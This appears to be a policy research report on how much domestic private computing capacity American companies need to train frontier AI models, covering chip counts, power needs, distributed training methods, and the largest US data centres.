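# How Much Private Computing Capacity the United States Needs at Home to Train Frontier AI Models

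## The question and where it came from

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. A company makes one by running a single, very large computation on tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly took 25,000 chips and about as much electricity as 25,000 American households use. Those figures come from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. It also found that firms based in the United States made about 70% of the models released between 2020 and late 2024 that set a record, at release, for the computation used to make them.

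These firms work in private data centres. Most of the buildings are in the United States, but the firms also build and rent in Europe, the Persian Gulf, Canada and elsewhere. If every foreign site shut down, could American companies still train frontier models, and what would they need in the United States to do so?

Answering the second of these questions means working out how many chips are needed, with how much power, and in clusters of what size. The answer depends on how large training runs become and how much domestic capacity is already busy serving customers, so a list of data centres is not enough to determine it.

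### Chips, clusters and the units that measure them

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Topic Overview* (2026), a primer from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. A cluster is a group of chips linked closely enough to work on one computation.

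Engineers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and they give the speed of a cluster in FLOP per second. The size of a training run is then a product of three things:

training FLOP = peak speed of the cluster × share of the peak in use × running time

OpenAI's models show how a longer training run and better use of chips can substitute for a faster cluster. By the Institute for Progress's figures, GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, its predecessor from three years earlier, but its cluster was only 6 times as fast. The rest came from a longer run (95 days rather than 15) and higher chip utilization (33% of peak performance rather than 20%). Together, the three factors give an increase of about 63 times (6 × 6.3 × 1.65), which is close to 70 given how rough the figures are.

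Training is the computation that produces a model. Inference is running the finished model to answer users or do work. A single inference job needs tens of chips, while a training run needs tens of thousands. Inference can also use older chips, and it benefits from being near the customer, who is waiting for a reply. A training run needs little communication with the outside world, so a developer can put it wherever there is land, power and hardware. This is why training could leave the United States, and why a developer could bring it back if the chips and power were available there.

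Training and inference are harder to separate inside a laboratory, because researchers constantly run unfinished models to test them and to generate material for further training. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) therefore counts both training and inference for research as part of frontier development. In this report, "domestic training capacity" likewise covers the final training run and the research that leads up to it, but not the chips that serve paying users.

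Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Epoch AI put the world total at 15 million in January 2026, and that this hardware needs more than 10 gigawatts (GW) of power, roughly twice what New York City uses.

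That works out at about 0.7 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Nvidia's server with eight actual H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 for each chip. Much of the difference comes from newer chips, which do more computation per watt, so a gigawatt supports more H100-equivalents every year. Capacity targets in gigawatts and in chips will therefore diverge unless both carry a date. Power figures also differ in what they cover. Some give IT power capacity, the electricity available to the computers alone, while others include cooling and other overheads. The Institute for Progress put the overhead at 30% for an average AI data centre, so 1 GW of IT power would need about 1.3 GW of supply.

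### What counts as private, domestic and robust

Private capacity means chips that companies own or rent, as opposed to those of governments and universities, whose share of the largest AI machines has shrunk, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Rented chips are included because two of the leading developers rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that OpenAI gets its computing capacity mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and that Anthropic uses Google and Amazon. Both firms would have close to zero capacity if only the chips they own were counted. Counting everything their cloud providers own would greatly overstate their capacity, since those providers have many other customers.

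Domestic capacity means chips on US soil, which is different from American-owned chips. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, make the same distinction for the whole AI supply chain, counting where firms have their headquarters separately from where the activity takes place. The two counts can differ widely. Switzerland has nine positions in the supply chain through firms with headquarters there and one through activity on its soil, while Vietnam has one through its firms and four through activity on its soil. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link establishes government control by itself.

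The distinction matters for computing capacity. An Amazon data centre in Bahrain is American property, but it would be no help if foreign sites were lost. A Chinese company may be renting a cluster in Virginia. The Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 on renting AI chips to Chinese firms, but ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out that it does not currently cover data centres inside the United States. Chips in the United States count as domestic training capacity only if they have power and American developers can use them.

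Computing capacity is robust if it allows training to continue after a specified loss. Capacity that could absorb a year without the Gulf clusters might fail if every foreign site closed for good. The definition must also specify what is to continue, which could be the current run, the next and larger run, or the yearly growth that developers expect. The question above assumes the worst case for location, the loss of all overseas clusters at once, because that sets an upper limit on what the United States would need to replace. This assumption does not imply that such a loss is likely. The question also excludes an interruption in the supply of new chips, most of which come from Taiwan. A fully equipped data centre in Texas would keep running through such an interruption, at least until its hardware wore out.

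### The worry of 2024

The idea that the United States should keep AI computing infrastructure at home became a policy programme in June 2024, when the Institute for Progress, a think tank, launched a series of papers called *Compute in America*. The series' first goal was to build that infrastructure in the United States. Its other goals, new energy technology and better security against theft, supported the first.

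Events that year made the series urgent. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi company, to build AI data centres in the region. In September Scala, an American-owned data centre firm, proposed a campus of about 5 GW in Brazil. Transformer's November 2024 article *Why AI companies are eyeing the Middle East* lists further deals by Amazon and Google in Saudi Arabia. According to the article, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had reportedly discussed building in the United Arab Emirates and turned to sites in the United States only after officials in Washington objected.

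Developers were looking for electricity above all. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher on AI hardware, told Transformer that a "power crunch" in the United States was driving the search. New transmission lines took ten years on average, and regulators had just turned down an Amazon plan to draw more power from a neighbouring nuclear plant. The Gulf states could build power stations quickly, and they had lighter permitting rules and money to invest.

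The objections in Washington were mostly about security. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Pilz and Yusuf Mahmood of the research organisation RAND both expected theft to be easier abroad, where American intelligence agencies have less reach. A host country could also pass chips on to China or rent them to Chinese firms, and it would gain a say over how developers used the machines. At the time, people paid much less attention to what would happen to American AI if the foreign sites stopped working.

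### The forecast and its assumptions

Tim Fist and Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress gave the strongest version of the worry in the second paper of the series. They warned that power demand from AI data centres worldwide could grow by 130 GW by 2030, while American generating capacity would grow by only 30 GW. If so, most new AI capacity would have to be built outside the United States.

The paper derives the 130 GW from chip production. It starts with the 4.8 million AI chips shipped in 2023 and assumes that output grows by 50% a year, the rate that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most AI chips, expected for its own AI business. It also assumes that a quarter of the installed chips are retired each year and that each GPU uses about one kilowatt, including its share of the server's power, and then adds the 30% for overheads. Some of the arithmetic is inconsistent. For example,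 the paper puts production in 2030 at around 40 million chips, but seven years of 50% growth from 4.8 million gives about 82 million.

Fist and Datta set out five estimates using more than one method, drawing partly on work by the research firm SemiAnalysis and the bank Goldman Sachs. The estimates vary widely.

| Basis of the estimate | Growth in world AI power demand | Period | Multiple of 30 GW |
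|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | 130 GW | 2024–2030 | 4.3 |
| Chip production, with more efficient buildings | 105 GW | 2024–2030 | 3.5 |
| SemiAnalysis | 90 GW | 2024–2028 | 3.0 |
| SemiAnalysis, with more efficient buildings | 78 GW | 2024–2028 | 2.6 |
| Goldman Sachs | 20 GW | 2024–2030 | 0.7 |

The multiples in the last column come from simple division. The paper reports a range of 60% to 330% of American growth, but its headline figures give a slightly different range.

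Fist and Datta thought that developers would find it cheapest to divide their capacity about evenly between training and inference, because more training lets a model reach the same quality in use with less computation. Training would then take about 65 of the 130 GW, more than double the power the United States was due to add for all purposes. Even if the country reserved all its new power for training, much of the training would still go abroad.

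How far this holds depends heavily on which row of the table is right. On the Goldman Sachs figure, training would need about 10 GW of new power worldwide, and the United States could host all of it with power left for other users. The supply estimate is weaker still. The 30 GW came from a 2021 outlook by the Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, which could hardly have included power stations that data centre developers would order years later because the grid could not meet their needs. Fist and Datta were urging developers to build gas turbines and other behind-the-meter generation, and they argued for changing course by describing what would follow "if these trends continue".

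Companies have built most of their capacity at home since then. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

### Why the question is live in December 2026

A high share of capacity at home does not settle whether the United States can do without the rest, and the sums at stake have become very large. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimate the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters in 2026 at about $670 billion, or about 2% of the country's economic output. Some of the building is going abroad. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia for frontier AI data centres there. Google plans to invest $15 billion in Finland, and Meta and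 Anthropic have proposals in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*.

Two events in 2026 added a worry about losing access to foreign data centres to the existing one about theft. In March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, and Brookings opens its August paper with this case. In November Trump, who had announced the Gulf agreements himself, threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres in other countries, though Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* notes that he gave no details and had not yet told his own officials. A decision in Washington, as well as an attack, could therefore end access to a foreign cluster, and companies that heed the threat would need room in the United States for whatever they had planned to build abroad.

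Brookings treats the policy problem as deciding which kinds of work can go to which countries, and on what terms. That is sensible, but it leaves open how much computing capacity must remain in the United States. The Commerce Department's November rule does not address this either, because it concerns Chinese access to computing abroad. ChinaTalk explains that the rule requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

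As far as the public record shows, no US law or agency has set a figure for domestic training capacity. In 2024, the Institute for Progress called for clusters of 5 GW within five years, but that figure is the size of a single cluster. Fist and Datta derived it from the growth of training runs and American firms' building plans, and did not consider how much capacity the country would need if the clusters abroad were gone.

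## What a frontier training run needs, and whether it can be split or moved

Whether the United States needs single clusters of 5 GW, as the Institute for Progress proposed, depends on how closely the chips in a training run must work together. If a run had to stay in one place, ten sites of 500 MW could not replace one site of 5 GW. If developers can divide a run among sites, smaller sites also add to the capacity available for it, and losing one does less harm. How closely the chips must work together varies with the stage of the work.

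### The stages of a run

Work on a new model begins with experiments. Researchers train small models to compare designs and data mixtures, then somewhat larger ones to check that the results hold. The chips running an experiment need fast links to each other but no link to the chips running other experiments, so a developer can spread this work over many sites.

In the next stage, pre-training, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and other data, cut into short pieces called tokens, and learns to predict the next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, which store what it learns. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 2 trillion parameters, on more than 30 trillion tokens. Pre-training needs the tightest links between chips of any stage, because all the chips work on the same parameters and have to synchronize them every few seconds.

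In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat successful approaches. Most of the computing goes into generating attempts. This is a form of inference, so small groups of chips can do it separately if they send back their results and periodically receive updated parameters. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* treats this work as easier to spread out than pre-training. Only the chips that update the parameters need links as fast as those used in pre-training.

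During a run, the system regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume. It contains the parameters, the running averages that guide later adjustments (the optimiser state) and the position reached in the data. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. Each step takes about 20 seconds, so it saves one about every 33 minutes. Sending a checkpoint to another site requires only ordinary network capacity.

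### How many chips and how much power

The formula for the size of a training run, turned around, gives the number of chips:

N = F / (p × u × t)

Here F is the run's FLOP, p is the peak speed of one chip, u is the share of that speed the run achieves, and t is the running time in seconds. The largest run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025 was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. With 35% utilisation and 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the result is:

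N = 5 × 10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 165,000 H100-equivalents

A hypothetical run ten times larger would need 1.65 million.

How much power this takes depends on the chip. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, draws 132 kilowatts. Epoch AI adds 10% for network and other equipment and multiplies by 1.35 for cooling and similar overheads, which gives about 196 kilowatts. The rack's peak is 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Halving that for 16-bit arithmetic gives the equivalent of about 180 H100s.

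| | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents at 35% utilisation | 165,000 | 1.65 million |
| GB200 racks | 920 | 9,200 |
| IT power capacity | 133 MW | 1.3 GW |
| Power supply including overheads | 180 MW | 1.8 GW |
| H100-equivalents at 17% utilisation | 340,000 | 3.4 million |
| H100-equivalents at 55% utilisation | 105,000 | 1.05 million |

The smaller run would fit at one existing site, since xAI's Colossus in Memphis had 350 MW by Epoch AI's count. The larger run may come soon. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the largest training runs grow by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. But growth has not been steady. OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI notes that companies kept adding computing capacity while the growth of training runs slowed.

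The last two rows of the table use the lowest and highest utilisation that Epoch AI has seen in notable training runs. Reinforcement learning lowers utilisation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training in their estimates for two Chinese developers. If half of the smaller run's operations were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, and the rest ran at 35%, the run would need about 370,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the figure above. Lower precision reduces the number of chips needed, because chips process 8-bit numbers up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

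### Why pre-training ties chips together

In each step of pre-training, the cluster processes a batch of data and calculates the gradient, the direction in which each parameter should change to improve the predictions. It then updates the parameters and starts the next batch. In synchronous training, the usual method, no chip begins the next step until all chips have finished and have the same parameters.

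A frontier model is far too big for one chip, so developers divide it in several ways at once. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this. Tensor parallelism splits individual multiplications among chips, which must then swap results constantly, so Meta keeps it within one zone of a building. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers of the model to different groups of chips, and Meta runs it between zones. Data parallelism gives each group its own copy of the model and part of the batch. The groups combine their gradients only once per step, and Meta lets this traffic cross between buildings. According to Salpekar and colleagues, a message to a chip in another building takes 30 times as long as one within the same rack.

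The volume of data is large because a gradient has one number for every parameter. At 16 bits per number, a model with 2 trillion parameters produces 32 terabits per step. If a step takes 20 seconds and the developer accepts a 5% delay, the exchange has to finish in one second, which requires a link of 32 terabits per second between sites. Over a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second, the same exchange would take almost an hour. The actual requirement is somewhat lower because chips can start sending gradients for some layers while still calculating others.

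In synchronous training, one broken chip can also stop all the others. Meta's Llama 3 run used 16,000 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting takes up to 10 minutes, so the cluster would do useful work only 44% of the time. They propose dividing the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with a full copy of the model, and restarting only the replica that failed while the others keep training. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80%. They measured the stall in one experiment with 98,000 GPUs, but checked the effect on model quality with only 256.

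Lost time increases the number of chips a run needs. If the 35% utilisation applies only while the cluster is running, the smaller run in the table needs about 207,000 H100-equivalents when 80% of the time is useful and 376,000 when 44% is. Meta places each replica inside one building, so in principle a run could also lose a whole building and continue on the remaining replicas.

### Spreading a run over fast links

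Developers already train across buildings. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model in several data centres, according to SemiAnalysis. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. Meta has run jobs on 100,000 GPUs across neighbouring buildings since Llama 4. Li and colleagues report high GPU utilisation in these jobs, with about 11% of the traffic passing between buildings.

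Greater distances add delay, since a signal in optical fibre needs about 5 microseconds per kilometre. Capacity is a problem too, because operators usually install less of it between sites than the chips could fill. Li and colleagues studied both effects. They connected two clusters through up to 500 km of fibre wound on spools and found that the time for an exchange rose in proportion to distance for nearly every message size. They also trained models over links cut to a sixteenth of full capacity. The best way to divide the work then depended on the model:

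- A model with 17 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, trained 28% faster with data parallelism between the sites than with pipeline parallelism.
- A 40-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, trained 49% faster with pipeline parallelism.

These percentages compare multi-site arrangements with each other, so they do not measure the loss relative to a single building. They suggest that a developer who moves a run to a different set of sites may have to rearrange it first. A simulation study, *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), warns that delays over tens to hundreds of kilometres can substantially reduce GPU utilisation, because the chips can no longer complete the exchange of data while they calculate.

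Nvidia ran the longest-distance test over fast links. In May 2025 it trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI, which does not say how much the distance slowed training.

Epoch AI's own study goes much further, with a hypothetical design for a 10 GW run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined in a ring by 4,800 km of fibre. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and each batch would take about 5 seconds. Signals would take 24 milliseconds to travel the ring, and sending the gradients would take another 190 milliseconds if each link carried 6 petabits per second. Together, these steps would take less than 5% of the batch time, so a 100-day run would take at most 5 days longer. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

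Some of the fibre already exists. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points to large amounts of unused "dark fibre" across the United States, and Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Still, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power. Every long link adds a point of failure, and a future training method might need more communication than today's.

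Splitting a training run across an ocean is much harder than splitting it within the United States. Epoch AI's design uses 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. A cluster in Europe or the Gulf is therefore poorly suited to synchronous pre-training with U.S. clusters. It is better used for separate jobs, such as experiments, reinforcement learning attempts or a whole run of its own. Losing it would stop those jobs but need not interrupt a run in Texas.

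### Spreading a run with little communication

Another approach is to exchange data less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed. Each site has its own copy of the model and trains it alone for a set number of steps, H. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved:

shared change = average over all sites of (parameters at the last exchange − parameters now)

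An outer optimiser uses this average to update the common model, every site copies the updated model, and the cycle repeats. This cuts total traffic by a factor of H. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in fragments at different times, which also lowers peak traffic.

Both versions still make every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes the waiting. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends the updated fragments back. A site that fails drops out and catches up when it returns.

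They compared their system with standard training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. In the longest test, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text tasks with their system and 70.1% with standard training. On image tasks, the averages were 58.8% and 58.7%. They then simulated the failures that 1.2 million chips would suffer if each broke down once a year. Their system did useful work 88% of the time. Standard training did useful work 58% of the time if it could continue on the remaining chips, and 27% if it could not.

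*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used a new method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links between them ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centres can provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation over the same links. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for standard training.

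Links this slow are also easy to find across an ocean, so the method could make overseas clusters useful for helping with pre-training. Losing them would also do less damage, because the remaining sites would continue training.

However, the evidence comes from small models. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the 5-billion-parameter test took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of Grok 4's estimated total. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the method compares better with standard training as models grow, but they tested only a narrow range of sizes.

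Other groups have had more trouble. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a run that used DiLoCo across three different supercomputers. Communication added only 6% to the training time, but the model was clearly worse than one trained in a single place. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for the single-site model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, describes DiLoCo's exchanges as still needing a lot of bandwidth and easily disrupted by slow or failing sites. It proposes a fix, which has been tested on models of up to about a billion parameters. Training over the public internet on thousands of scattered computers is even further behind, and Epoch AI contrasts it with training at large sites that have dedicated fibre.

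For a frontier run in late 2026, several American sites with fast links between them are a credible substitute for one giant cluster. Using sites with only ordinary connections is promising, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a frontier-scale run that way.

### Moving an interrupted run

A run that loses its whole cluster can resume elsewhere if a recent checkpoint survives. Storage on the same campus could be lost along with the chips, so the developer needs a copy in another region. Keeping one there takes fairly little storage and bandwidth. A checkpoint commonly takes about 14 bytes per parameter, including the optimiser state, or 28 terabytes for a model with 2 trillion parameters. A link of 10 gigabits per second can carry that in a little over six hours. A developer who sent copies continuously would lose less than a day of work.

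The training data has to be at the new site too. Thirty trillion tokens of text occupy roughly 120 terabytes at four bytes each, which would take more than a day to transfer over the same link, and images and video would add to this. Storing a second copy there in advance is easier. The checkpoint records the run's position in the data, so the run can continue without skipping or repeating any.

Software is a bigger problem if the new site has another type of chip. Code tuned for Nvidia's GPUs needs changes to run on Google's TPUs, and the developer also has to divide the model to suit the new network. Google's researchers mixed two generations of TPU in one run, with some chips 18% slower than others, and matched the quality of fully synchronous training. This is good evidence that a run can move within one family of chips, but weaker evidence that it can switch to another maker's. Companies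 that already use several types of chip have an advantage. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

Free machines are the hardest thing to find. If a run with 50 days to go lost 30% of its chips, it would need about 71 days on the rest, assuming speed falls in proportion to the number of chips. If it lost all of them, it would immediately need another cluster of similar size. Companies rarely leave that much hardware idle, so the replacement chips would most likely come from those already running experiments or serving customers.

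### How developers divide their computing capacity

Final training runs account for a small share of what AI developers spend on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Similar estimates for two Chinese developers, based on their stock market filings, are 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about its video models, and drops to 12.2% without them.

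These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a higher share of the FLOP performed, because experiments use chips less efficiently, with more waiting and more failed jobs. But spending is more useful for planning capacity, because a chip waiting between experiments is still occupied. If a developer carries out one run a year of the smaller size in the table, and that run takes a tenth of its research and development computing, the developer would need about 450,000 H100-equivalents all year, nearly three times the number the run uses for 100 days.

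Sources disagree more about inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues for the same roughly even split between training and inference that the Institute for Progress assumed in its forecast. But Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research in 2024, with the cost of research spread over several years, which puts inference at about 31% of the total.

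Anthropic's share is similar, according to calculations by Tom's Hardware based on the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a planned stock market listing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of this, down from 44% a year earlier, while training, research and the company's own use of its models accounted for at least 66%.

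Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as training. OpenAI spent less than half as much on inference as on research and development, but nearly four times as much as on final training runs. Scarcity also affects how much companies spend on inference. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it has, so its inference spending reflects how much capacity it chose to give them, and inference's share could rise as new chips arrive.

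Anthropic manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", which should make it easier to reassign chips if some are lost. But taking chips from customers would be expensive, because the company earned almost $7 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving them in the first half of 2026. A developer in that position would probably cut experiments first to keep the final run going, which would slow work on the next model.

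## Where American AI companies' computing capacity stands

A developer that lost a cluster abroad would look for replacement chips in the United States. Whether it found them would depend on how many chips the country has, who owns them and who is already using them. No complete public inventory exists. Most of the public figures are estimates from one organisation, Epoch AI, which bases them on company filings, customs data, building permits and satellite images. Two of its estimates may agree partly because they share data.

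### The world total and its growth

Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the finished machines then take weeks or months to install. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running at the end of the year. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were running, and each developer's share of that total is a third higher than in the one-quarter case.

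These totals compare chips by peak speed alone. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. Memory and the links between chips also affect performance, especially for inference. A November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *AI chips* accounts for both. Capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak speed grew 2.6-fold.

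The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. The world's total stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new that year. If the 2.5-fold growth continues, sales in 2026 will add about 33 million and bring the total to about 53 million. Epoch AI sees weak signs of a slowdown, but these may only reflect the wait for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

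### What each way of counting misses

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* used public sources to identify about 500 computing clusters from 2019 to early 2025. Each had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time it started up. The United States had about 75% of the clusters' combined performance and China 15%. Companies' share of the total was 80%, up from 40% in 2019.

The list covered only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity. It included about half the systems used for the 25 largest training runs, but had little information on Google, which seldom publicises where it installs its TPUs. Information on China was also limited, and Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds for that reason. By September 2026, Epoch AI's newer list, *AI data centers*, which relies heavily on satellite images and permits,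 covered an estimated 44% of world capacity at 86 sites.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the American share of the computing capacity added since 2022 was 72% and that China's was about 10%, including chips that China made itself. It based these estimates on customs records and data on domestic production. Customs records include chips that no company has announced, because most AI chips cross a border between the factory and the data centre.

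However, customs records can miss chips that are shipped on to another country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. It estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. The median implies that China had about 2 million in all, or 10% of the chips sold worldwide by then, which fits the customs estimate. Even accurate customs data would not show who owns a chip, who uses it or whether it has power.

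Counting capacity by owner means starting with chip makers' revenue and allocating their sales to customers. Epoch AI used this method and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of world capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The count excludes smuggled chips and does not consider where chips are located. It also assigns rented chips to the cloud company, even when a single customer uses the whole site.

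The American share by location and the hyperscalers' share by ownership are nearly the same, but they cover different sets of chips. Individual sites show how far location, ownership and use can diverge:

| Site | Location | Chip owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Lake Mariner | New York State | Fluidstack, a cloud company | Anthropic and G42 |
| Start Campus Sines | Portugal | Nscale, a cloud company | Microsoft |
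| Stargate UAE (not yet running) | Abu Dhabi | Probably G42 | OpenAI |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | Unknown | Unknown |

All of Lake Mariner counts as American because of its location, even though G42 is an Emirati company. The hyperscalers' total excludes Sines and Stargate UAE, although Sines serves Microsoft and Stargate UAE is for OpenAI.

American companies also run much of the capacity abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56%. The data end in the third quarter of 2024 and mix existing sites with planned ones. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the total value, so the American share may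 be higher. They also cite a much lower figure for the share of world computing capacity inside the United States, 54%, from the Synergy Research Group, but that figure is not limited to AI chips.

### The largest sites in the United States

The five largest AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks are all in the United States. The power and capacity figures below come from the late November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the names of the users come from a list it published in June.

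| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power capacity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

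SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is part of the rocket company SpaceX. Cursor makes software for programmers. Together the five sites have 4.4 GW, or 28% of the 15.7 GW at the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list. Cooling and other overheads raise the power needed by the 99 sites to 20.4 GW. Their average draw is typically 60–80% of capacity, because some machines are idle or under maintenance.

A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 165,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, and each of the five could hold several such runs at once. A run ten times larger would need 1.65 million, which none of the five has, although Colossus 2 comes close. OpenAI could reach that number by combining Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta, which together have 1.79 million, but only if Microsoft gave up its part of Atlanta and both sites stopped all other work.

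The figures for individual data centers are rough. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that gives a range of about 890 to 1,740 MW. In early November, the same ranking listed New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, with 946 MW.

Some changes in estimated capacity reflect new buildings, and others better information. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows Abilene going from 421 to 824 MW in five days. About half of that increase was a revision of the earlier estimate, and the rest was new capacity coming into service. In October, Epoch AI also cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million.

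The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months. Epoch AI expects the largest sites to reach the following sizes:

| Site | Projected IT power capacity | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
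| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
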